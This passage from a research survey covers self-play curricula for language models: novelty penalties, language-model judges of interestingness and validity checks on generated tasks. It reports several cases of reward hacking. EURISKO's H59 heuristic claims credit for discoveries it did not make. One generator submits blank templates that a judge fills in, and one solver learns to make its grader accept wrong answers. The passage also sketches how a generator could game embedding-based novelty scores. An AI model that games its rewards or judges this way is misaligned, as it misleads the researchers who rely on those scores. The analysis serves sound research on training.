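Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier ones. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Both figures are probably high partly because they told GPT-4o to count a shared technique as duplication and to favor "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise could come from the growing archive, which makes a close match easier to find.

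Some of their examples don't clearly separate the two illusions. To illustrate the surface illusion, they list three phrasings of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Under R-Zero's rules, the first two have a BLEU score of about 0.63, or a distance of about 0.37, so the penalty would have grouped them if they had been in the same batch. The generator wrote them in different rounds, so they illustrate the local illusion. A better example of the surface illusion is a pair of questions about painting houses that use different stories and numbers but the same counting method.

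### Comparing solutions instead of questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's basic reward but changes what it compares:

1. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The model must move the question's numbers into a list of inputs and use neutral names, such as x and y, in place of "rabbits" or "cars."
2. A second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar programs close together. The system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.
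3. A memory bank stores the embeddings of earlier questions that were of suitable difficulty.
4. The generator receives a penalty for similarity within the batch, as before, and another for similarity to the memory bank.
5. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old skills while the generator moves on to new ones.

The first two steps should turn the hens problem and the garage problem into almost the same program. The memory penalty uses a question's similarity to its closest match in the bank, m, and its average similarity to the whole bank, a:

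penalty = ½ × max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, a − 0.25)

The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages staying in a crowded area. For example, if m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25.

This discourages repetition but doesn't rule it out. In Li and colleagues' formula, the difficulty reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, so it can't exceed 0.5. An exact copy of an old question has m = 1, and if a is 0.35, its penalty is 0.30. If half of the solver's answers agree (s = 0.5), the copy still gets a reward of 0.20 before any penalty for similarity within its batch. A completely new question on which 85% of the solver's answers agree gets only 0.15.

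The table shows the solver's average score on seven math benchmarks.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was only slightly ahead of R-Zero after three rounds. After five rounds, the gap between their smaller models was large, mostly because R-Zero's had fallen back to about where it started.

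R-Diverse's average rose in every round for both models, but small changes may be noise. The smaller model's score on one competition test, AIME 2025, ranged from 2% to 16% across rounds. Without that test, the model's average would have dipped slightly in the fourth round, though the fifth would still have been the best.

The questions also became less repetitive. GPT-4o judged 53% of them to be duplicates, down from 59%, even though the archive had grown. The questions stayed near the intended difficulty. In each round, the previous round's solver correctly answered between 47% and 51% of a sample of the new questions.

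Removing the memory bank lowered the smaller model's final average from 52.6 to 49.6, while removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5. Remembering earlier questions may have mattered more than measuring similarity better, but the two results differ by less than a point, and Li and colleagues give no error estimates for these scores.

### Ways around the new measure

The next table compares the three kinds of distance. Its entries follow from how the measures work, assuming changes in wording don't mislead the solvers or the coding model.

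| New task, compared with the earlier one | Distance in wording | Distance in solver ranks | Distance in solution code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy (Task D) | grows with each new name | near zero | near zero |
| Garage problem, after the hens problem | large | near zero | near zero |
| Multiplication with more digits (Task C) | small | small if the same solvers stay ahead | near zero |
| Hens problem with extra steps added | small to moderate | small if the same solvers stay ahead | larger |

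The last row shows the most obvious way to game R-Diverse. A generator could change a question's answer from the number of rabbits to the sum of the digits of that number's square. This adds lines to the program, which moves its embedding, but the solver needs no new idea. The extra steps also create more chances for error, so a question that was too easy could move closer to the ideal difficulty, much as extra either/or clauses made theorems harder. Padding questions this way would then raise both parts of the reward.

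The generator could also exploit the coding model. One program might solve a problem with a formula, and another might solve the same problem by trying every possibility. If certain phrases make the coding model switch between these methods, the generator could learn to use those phrases. Neither the coding model nor the embedding model changes during training, so this trick would keep working.

The measure can also make the opposite mistake and treat different problems as similar. Many problems involve finding the smallest number with some property, and a simple program for any of them tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits. These programs look much alike even when a person would need quite different ideas to solve the problems. The penalty could then push the generator away from useful variety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail in fields where solutions are hard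 to express as code.

Novel code also doesn't show that a question has an answer. One sample question, from the first round, is to find the smallest number n whose square has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. Another, from the fifth round, requires a certain remainder to be prime for every divisor of a number. But 1 is always a divisor, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime. The coding model is instructed to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and write a program for that, so even an impossible question can earn credit for novelty. These two questions aren't evidence that training pushed the generator toward impossible questions, since one of them comes from the first round.

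Li and colleagues report no case of gaming, but their tests might have missed it. GPT-4o checked each new question against only the three earlier questions that the embeddings ranked as most similar. If the generator had exploited a weakness in the embeddings, the question it repeated might not have been among those three. The benchmark scores don't depend on the embeddings, and they rose over five rounds, which suggests that any gaming had not yet done serious harm.

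### Limiting the generator's choices

Another approach is to restrict what the generator can write instead of scoring how novel its tasks are. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian et al., 2026) does this with small models that learn to call software tools. Before the generator writes a task, the system randomly draws a specification and puts it in the generator's prompt. The specification sets the subject area, the type of context, the number of tools available, and the number of tool calls in the solution. Because the designers set the probabilities, a generator that follows its instructions can't drift toward a subject whose tasks score well.

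The 1.5-billion-parameter solver's average score on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. However, Acikgoz and colleagues' ablations don't test the specifications separately, so it is unclear how much the specifications helped. The generator is rewarded for tasks that are well formed, consistent and suitably difficult, but not for matching the specification. It could learn to ignore part of the specification, or write the same kind of task for every subject.

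The evidence for restricting the generator's vocabulary is more direct. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) modifies R-Zero to block a random 15% or 25% of the generator's tokens. A few tokens needed for formatting are never blocked. The system draws a new set of blocked tokens for each batch, both while the generator trains and while it writes the solver's questions.

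Blocking tokens makes it hard for the generator to rely on a fixed template. If a template needs ten different unprotected tokens, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches when the system blocks 25% of tokens, and in about 20% when it blocks 15%. The generator can't learn to evade the block, since a blocked token has no chance of appearing. But it can use synonyms, so in principle it could keep asking the same questions in different words.

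Dineen and colleagues therefore measured more than wording. They found that most of the collapse in R-Zero's useful variety happened between the first and second rounds, and that standard measures of word overlap did not detect it. With vocabulary dropout, the questions stayed more diverse throughout training, including in their meaning and in an estimate of how much a solver could learn from them.

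The effect on the solver depended on the model's size. These are average scores on six math benchmarks after five rounds:

| Generator | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained solver) | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Full vocabulary | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

For the larger model, blocking 25% of tokens added 4.4 points. If the errors on the six benchmarks are independent, this gain has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is probably real. Two existing methods that adjust the generator's training updates to keep its output varied added only about 2 points each. Making the generator's choice of words more random didn't work, because the generator could no longer produce enough valid questions to fill a batch.

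For the smaller model, the milder block added 1.0 point and the stronger one subtracted 1.8 points, but both differences are less than twice their standard errors. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a small model may not have the capacity to write good questions when so many tokens are blocked.

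## Rewarding interestingness as judged by a model

A task can differ from every earlier task in wording and solution and still not be worth learning. Some designers therefore reward interestingness, a judgement that a task is both new and worthwhile. A language model now usually makes this judgement, but programs that rated their own discoveries had problems with such scores decades earlier.

### EURISKO's highest-rated rule

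In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that searched for new mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics suggested what to explore, and others rated the discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness," according to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

AM could not invent new heuristics, so Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, that could (Lenat, 1983). Every concept and heuristic in EURISKO had a Worth of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with its record of useful results. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that H59 waited for the program to make a conjecture with high Worth, then added its own name to the list of discoverers.

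This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. The eventual solution was a small body of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

H59 edited the credits to claim conjectures it had not discovered, rather than exploiting a bad definition of interestingness. The conjectures may have been excellent, and a better judge would not have helped while H59 could still edit the credits. Today's task generators usually can't edit their scores, but they can still influence them because the judge reads text they write.

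EURISKO also had a human judge, Lenat. While it was designing fleets for a space-combat game, he reviewed its work after roughly every 12 hours of computing, deleting heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding good ones. That comes to about 100 reviews over the project's 1,300 hours. A person can't review tasks this way when a generator writes thousands a day.

### The argument for a model as judge

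Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, propose using a language model instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Even among tasks that a solver can learn, there are endless trivial variants. A household robot could keep learning new ways to arrange the silverware and never learn anything else.
2. When researchers turn novelty or interestingness into a formula, systems that optimize the formula find worthless ways to score well.
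3. Language models have learned what people find interesting or boring, because people write about it constantly.
4. A language model should therefore choose which of the learnable tasks are worth practicing.

The claim about trivial variants is plausible because Task C (the longer multiplication) and Task D (the renamed copy) are both learnable, and a generator could produce any number of either.

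The claim that optimization defeats every fixed formula is too broad. Word-based novelty scores have failed repeatedly, but nobody has reported a generator exploiting Enhanced POET's comparison of solver rankings, for example. If the claim were true, it would also count against using a language model as the judge, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is itself a fixed, though very complicated, rule for scoring tasks.

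A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. Simple formulas leave out most of what people mean by "interesting." A language model leaves out less, so a generator should have to search harder for worthless tasks that score well. Zhang and colleagues accept that such tasks will exist. They expect any model to develop faults once it becomes an optimization target, and warn that training a generator to raise the judge's scores might eventually make those scores useless. As a remedy, they suggest repeatedly retraining the judge on new human ratings.

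A model judge has a clear advantage over the solve rate because it can read the task. It could recognize that Task C is only more multiplication, while Task E teaches a reusable way to trace errors. But it would have to see the original to recognize Task D as a copy, follow the walls of Task A's maze to see that the goal is unreachable, and read Task B's test code to see that the result is random. Designers therefore usually combine the judge with some measure of what the solver can learn.

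### OMNI and the boring tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They defined 15 tasks from the game as interesting, including collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 "boring" tasks that repeated the originals with larger numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They then added 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks and counted every attempt at these as a failure.

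The baseline curriculum used learning progress alone. It kept two running averages of the solver's success on each task, one of which responded more slowly to change. The larger the gap between the averages, the more often the solver practiced the task, whether its success was rising or falling.

This curriculum correctly avoided the impossible tasks, but it gave too much practice to boring ones. Whenever the solver's success at collecting a particular amount of wood changed, the curriculum gave that task more practice, even though it was almost the same as several others.

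OMNI added GPT-3 as a judge and gave it a description of the game, a list of tasks the solver already did well, and some examples of choosing interesting tasks. If GPT-3 classified a task as boring, the system multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001. If all 105 possible tasks showed equal learning progress, selecting tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14% of practice to the 15 interesting ones, while OMNI with an accurate judge would devote more than 99% to them.

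The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the solver succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| Curriculum | Possible tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's solver also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with about 46, even though it rarely practiced them. This supports the claim that these tasks were not worth much separate practice. However, *CompassPlay*'s results with renamed theorems suggested that trivial variants can sometimes be useful.

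GPT-3 worked almost as well as a perfect judge that used the researchers' own labels. But those labels made the job easy, since a rule that ignored numbers would have caught every boring task. Zhang and colleagues also tried boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or used synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood." The synonym tasks are close to Task D, and a simple rule would have more trouble catching them. OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. The main comparisons did not include a novelty formula, so they don't show that a model judges better than a formula.

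In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, OMNI's solver learned 8 tasks, compared with 4 for learning progress and 1 for random choice. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 wrote the tasks and the code to check them, and the solver learned 13. The baselines, which drew on randomly generated tasks, learned 2 and 0. Many of the random tasks were too hard, so the kitchen result may show mainly that GPT-4's tasks were easier than random ones.

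### OMNI-EPIC and tasks written as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method to tasks in which a model programs the whole simulated world. The system keeps an archive of tasks and adds to it as follows:

1. It picks an archived task at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five that a solver has learned and five that solvers have failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
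2. The same model writes Python code for the world, the rewards and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets several chances to fix it.
3. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it judges the task uninteresting, the system discards it.
4. A simulated wheeled robot trains on the task, starting from the skills that another robot learned on a similar one.
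5. If the robot succeeds, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, the system revises the task and tries again, and eventually records it as failed.

The second judgement is useful because the generator is shown only a small part of the archive and might repeat a task it wasn't shown. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, however, GPT-4o rejected only one of 23 tasks, so this filter can't have done much to shape the curriculum. The robots learned 16 of the remaining tasks and failed 6.

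To test the effect of interestingness, Faldor and colleagues removed both the judge and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt. The resulting tasks were less diverse, as measured by how widely their embeddings spread over a grid. Because both were removed together, the test doesn't show how much the judge contributed. There were also only three runs per method, so even if the change made no difference, all three OMNI-EPIC runs would beat all three runs of the other version one time in 20.

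Another comparison counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that a robot eventually solved, and that a language model judged interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored highest, but it had already used a language model to remove uninteresting tasks, so the last condition favored it. It also scored highest without that condition, which is better evidence.

Further ablations changed what the generator knew about the solver. The results appear to come from single runs.

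| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| No failed tasks shown to the generator | 7 |
| Archived examples chosen at random | 5 |
| Prompt doesn't ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

The last row suggests that asking only for interesting tasks can produce tasks that are far too hard. But the revised prompt also included a request for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects," which alone could have made the tasks harder.

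A task with an interesting description can also have a faulty success check. In one generated task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. The code records a success whenever the robot touches the wall, so the robot could pass by driving around the box and bumping into the wall. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robots, and their judgments of success matched the automatic ones 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask them whether the tasks were interesting.

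Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC used the judge's verdicts to train a generator's weights. In OMNI-EPIC, the generator and the judge both stayed fixed, and the generator's proposals changed only because the archive in its prompt changed. These experiments show that a model can help select tasks, but they don't test whether its judgements would remain reliable if a generator were trained to satisfy them.

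### Do models and people find the same problems interesting?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models' judgements match people's. Sixty-three people with college math experience and 12 language models rated how interesting and how difficult 18 short math problems were, from 0 to 100. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from American school competitions.

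Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted the average opinion about as well as another group of people did, at least on this small set.

The models matched the spread of human judgments less well. People disagreed with each other about a problem much more than most models varied between repeated answers, though a mixture of four models came close to the human spread. In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad rated what makes a problem interesting, and most models did not reproduce the range of the competitors' answers.

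On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings. The figure was 90% or more for the reasoning models and above 80% for most of the other models. If a judge treats "interesting" as nearly the same as "difficult," rewarding its verdicts could bring back the problems of rewarding difficulty. A generator might then earn a high score by making a problem look harder.

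A task generator's judge also has to rate problems that a model wrote, and on these the judges agreed with people much less. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked 30 people to rate the rest. They found many fairly interesting, with average ratings around 60 for all three models. The judge that agreed best with people had a correlation of only 0.34, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Judges that had done well on human-written problems did no better here than the others.

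This result is uncertain. The reported statistics imply that the comparison used about 24 problems, so the true correlation for that judge could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 0.65. The generated problems may also have been more alike in quality, which would make a high correlation less likely.

Even a weak judge can help select interesting tasks. If ratings follow a bell curve, the 1% of tasks that a judge rates highest will average 2.67r standard deviations above the mean in people's ratings, where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. That is about 2.4 standard deviations for the best judge on human-written problems and 0.9 for the best on model-written ones. But the calculation assumes a fixed supply of tasks, and training the generator could shift it toward tasks on which the judge and people disagree.

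Even if the model's judgments of interestingness matched people's perfectly, rewarding them would not guarantee useful practice. When Bailey and colleagues asked for interesting theorems from a generator that couldn't see the targets, the results were not useful practice.

### Training a generator against a judge

There is little direct evidence about generators that learn to satisfy a judge of interestingness. The closest case involves research ideas, which aren't tasks in the usual sense because they have no checker. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had received more citations. Training raised their 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

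They then used this judge to train models that propose follow-up ideas to existing papers. The generator writes a group of G ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (G − 1)

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. It stays the same whether the ideas improve or the generator learns to exploit the judge, so Tong and colleagues needed a separate test to see what training had done.

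In that test, three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential impact. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas over the untrained one's in 81.5% of comparisons. Using different models for the test helps rule out tricks that work only on the original judge, but not tricks that work on language models generally. When the original judge had no training on citations, the generator still won 73.0% of comparisons. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning what scientists cite, and some of it may reflect a writing style that language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

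Generators have clearly exploited judges in related settings. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a generator of research ideas whose judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The generator had learned to submit a blank template with a placeholder where the idea should have been, and the judge filled in the idea from the abstract and scored it as a full match. The developers discovered this only by reading highly rated outputs, and fixed it by changing the judge. This judge measured similarity to a known answer, not interestingness, but the exploit worked because language models tend to complete unfinished text, a weakness that a simple formula would not have had.

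In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), the generator writes false or unsupported answers to train a model that detects them, and the detector's feedback provides the generator's reward. The generator found shortcuts, so the developers added two checks to confirm that its answers contained such errors. It then learned to write trivial or meaningless answers, or to refuse to answer, so the developers added a penalty for that too.

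*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same pattern in a solver. A language model graded the solver's work by answering questions about it. At first, the solver became more accurate. Much later in training, its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the grader answer "yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the grader the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented this drop in accuracy.

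Generators don't always exploit the judging model within a typical run. The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, for example, remained reliable for 200 rounds, although it didn't rate general interest and determined only part of the generator's reward.

Zhang and colleagues propose occasional human ratings, which would serve the same purpose for interestingness as those correct answers. The ratings would be less reliable, since people often disagree about what is interesting, and someone would have to keep collecting them as the generator moved on to new kinds of task.

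## Validity checks on generated tasks

A task that a judge rates as interesting can still be impossible or have a wrong reference answer. Most systems therefore check that generated tasks are valid before training on them. Tasks with undetected faults still get through, and some faults are much harder to detect than others.

### Four properties

A task that deserves a place in the curriculum has four properties:

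- It is well-formed: none of its parts is missing, and any code in it runs.
- It is unambiguous: the statement and starting situation settle which answers are correct, and the checker passes those answers and no others.
- It is solvable: an attempt can succeed.
- It is useful: practice on it makes the solver better at something else that the designers care about.

Task A, the walled-in maze, isn't solvable. Task B's random test doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Tasks C and D have the first three properties but are of little use, and only Task E has all four. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the correctness of a training environment by three similar properties, which are that its tasks can be carried out, have valid solutions, and come with reliable checkers.

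| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | The task is well-formed | A statement that makes no sense |
| Run it several times | The result doesn't visibly vary | A fixed but arbitrary rule |
| Run a known solution | At least one answer passes | Correct answers that fail, wrong ones that pass |
| Compare independent solvers' answers | The recorded answer is probably right | Mistakes that the solvers share |
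| Train on the task and test elsewhere | The task is useful | Little, but it takes a training run |

*CLI-Universe* (2026) generates command-line tasks, each with a known solution. A task's tests must fail in the starting state and pass after the solution has run. To check the quality of such tests, its developers also generated tests for 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. The benchmark's official solutions passed the new tests on 91% of the tasks and failed them on about eight.

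To check math questions, Wolf and colleagues have two larger models from different developers answer each question twice, and the system scores the question only if all four answers agree. Agreement is useful only to the extent that the solvers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two solvers is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten, then under 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 30% are wrong. Requiring agreement also excludes questions too hard for the models doing the checking.

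As *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) points out, a contradictory question can't have a correct answer. Two solvers may still give it the same answer if they guess the same intended meaning.

### How many generated tasks are broken

Several teams have published counts of faulty tasks in large synthetic collections. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model build 500 websites, with tasks to carry out on them. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each. Missing buttons and workflow steps were less common than bad content, but more likely to make a task impossible. *FACET* (2026) generated tasks for agents that use the command line, and *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) generated machine-learning projects.

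In those cases, each system's own checks found the faults. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) instead audited three existing pools of terminal tasks, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether a competent agent that followed the instructions would pass. TMax was the cleanest pool. People checked a random sample of 150 programming problems from the *X-Coder* (2026) collection.

| Source | Tasks | Result |
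|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6,842 website tasks | 48.6% feasible at first, 94.8% after repair |
| *FACET* | 7,446 terminal tasks | 38.4% valid at first, 81.6% after repair |
| *Synthetic Sandbox* | 1,200 machine-learning tasks | 76.0% passed every check |
| *Learning Generalizable Behaviors* | TMax terminal tasks | 35.8% clean, 40.4% with too weak a checker |
| *X-Coder* | 150 sampled programming tasks | 90.0% well-defined, 87.3% with a correct solution |

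These percentages use different standards, so they can't be used to rank the collections, but they show that faults are common even in finished training sets. Weak checkers were the most common fault in all three terminal pools. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) lists TMax at 14,600 tasks, so about 5,900 of them would have weak checkers. Running a known solution can't expose this fault, because a checker that accepts almost anything also accepts the known solution.

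Some faults are easy to remove once noticed. X-Coder chose its tests' expected outputs by vote, and 12.7% of the sampled tasks had wrong ones. Of these errors, 94% came from tests whose expected output was empty, so the developers added a rule that rejects such tests.

None of these audits followed a generator through training. They show how often faults occur, but not whether a particular objective makes them more common.

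### Broken tasks with a good solve rate

Tests can reject a correct answer, often because they require something the task never mentions, or accept a wrong one because they check too little. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) rates software tasks on these two faults separately, as "task clarity" and "test coverage."

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how such faults relate to the solve rate. They audited SWE-Gym, a training set whose tasks were built from real code changes on GitHub rather than written by a model. Two language models from different companies examined each test condition that a repair had to satisfy. A condition counted as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative repair that followed the task description. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one faulty condition. Two of the researchers checked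 45 flagged conditions without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

In a sample of 512 training tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A solve rate of zero therefore often means that a task is faulty rather than hard. Giving a generator no reward for tasks with a solve rate of zero should steer it away from many faulty tasks.

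But GRPO gets no training signal from a task that the solver always fails, so the faulty tasks that affect training are those with mixed results. They made up about 17% of the sample and about 20% of the groups of attempts with mixed results. One of these tasks was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The task description didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the exact wording from the original project. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. The resulting solve rate of 25% is almost ideal under the Self-play SWE-RL reward, but it partly measured how well the solver guessed the sentence.

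The researchers then trained models on sets of equal size and matched difficulty. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. With three runs per set, each difference is slightly under two standard errors, but the difference in average gain is nearly three standard errors. Removing the never-solved tasks from the original set did not produce a similar improvement on average.

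### When there is no answer key

Running a Python program shows its output, but there may be no similar way to get the correct answer to a math question written in ordinary language. R-Zero samples ten answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. Its generator gets the highest difficulty score when only half of the ten answers match that one.

This rewards ambiguous questions. Suppose a question has two equally natural readings and the solver picks one at random. About half of its answers match the most common one, so the question scores near the maximum even if the solver always answers correctly under the reading it picks. Training then rewards whichever reading produced the most common answer. Unlike Task B, the question loses its high score once the solver settles on one reading. But the solver has learned only an arbitrary preference, and the generator can write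 another ambiguous question.

The vote is also unreliable on the questions that score best. If the solver is equally likely to give the right answer or one common mistake, the vote is equally likely to pick either. When it picks the mistake, training penalizes the correct answers.

Huang and colleagues use only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match. They note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable, so the filter also checks quality. Without it, their 4-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on math and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. The filter removes easy questions too, so ambiguity may not explain the whole drop. An ambiguous question can still pass the filter if the solver's answers split evenly between two readings.

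Answers from stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, served as the reference for measuring how often the vote was right. The last column shows a version in which a single model both generated and solved the tasks.

| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | One model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 34% |

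By the third round, the two estimates for the standard version differ by 14 points. GPT-4o's estimates are based on 200 questions per round and have a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither model always answers correctly, but both sets of estimates fall steadily.

The decline in label quality could not be detected from the difficulty of the questions, which stayed close to the generator's target of one half answered correctly. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the previous round's solver got 48%, 53% and 45% of the questions right over the three rounds.

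Wrong labels may not be the only cause of R-Zero's later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%, though wrong labels may harm smaller models more. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, its labels were less accurate throughout than with two separate models, and its math score peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

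### Seven runs with and without a gate

The two runs in which Pu and colleagues changed only the gate belong to a larger experiment that also varied the rewards. It tested seven combinations, each in both Python and the small artificial language. The generator always earned 1 − s, but the researchers varied three parts of the system:

- They measured s against either the program's real output or the output that the generator claimed for it.
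- They rewarded the solver either for matching the real output or for agreeing with itself. Under the agreement reward, if 10 of its 16 attempts give the same answer, each of those attempts earns 10/16.
- They either applied the strict gate, which admits only programs with a repeatable output, or left it open.

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

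| Generator scored against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | No | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | No | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | No | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | No | 0.7% | 18% |

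The ungated solvers collapsed in two ways. Those rewarded for agreement reached a false consensus. The easiest way to raise this reward is to give the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all earn 1, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and cannot correct a wrong answer. In Python, the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps. With the gate, the gap stayed near zero even for a solver that was never graded on a real output. This may be because separate attempts can also agree by working out the answer, provided that the task has a definite one.

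Solvers rewarded for matching the real output collapsed only in Python, because the Python tasks included ambiguous programs. In the artificial language, they stayed near their starting accuracy.

Pu and colleagues also report that, among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver paradoxically collapsed sooner when its generator was scored against real outputs. They think this generator wrote cleaner programs, and that the solver could reach a false consensus on those more quickly.

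This explanation is open to doubt for three reasons. The gate also lets through only clean programs, yet solvers with the same agreement reward did well when it was in place. In the artificial language, the solver whose generator was scored against real outputs reached the higher final accuracy, 38% against 18%. And the evidence for the paradox is mainly a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero.

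### Letting some invalid tasks through

In practice, a gate will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many are tolerable. They repeated the Python run with an agreement reward and claimed outputs, and admitted each invalid program with a fixed probability, called the leak rate.

A 5% leak widened the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. The collapse was less visible in the average over a broader mix of tests, which was 33% with a 40% leak, slightly above its starting level of 31% but far below the 62% reached with the strict gate.

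The share of invalid tasks in the curriculum depends on the generator as well as the leak rate. If half of the generator's proposals are invalid, a 20% leak rate makes about 17% of the admitted tasks invalid, and a 40% leak rate makes about 29% invalid. If nine in ten proposals are invalid, those shares rise to about 64% and 78%. The dangerous leak rate could therefore be quite different in another system.

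In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42%, compared with 67% in the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Late leaks may be more harmful, or results may vary a lot from run to run.

With the strict gate, only about 0.7% of the generator's proposals were eligible for the curriculum late in training. Admitting up to 20% of invalid programs didn't raise this share, so Pu and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of tasks at a suitable difficulty rather than to the gate. In the strict run with real outputs for both roles, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

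### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward design, determines whether self-play is stable. Their Python results fit this well. All three gated runs learned, and all four ungated runs collapsed. With the gate in place, replacing the solver's real-output reward with an agreement reward lowered performance by only about 4 points.

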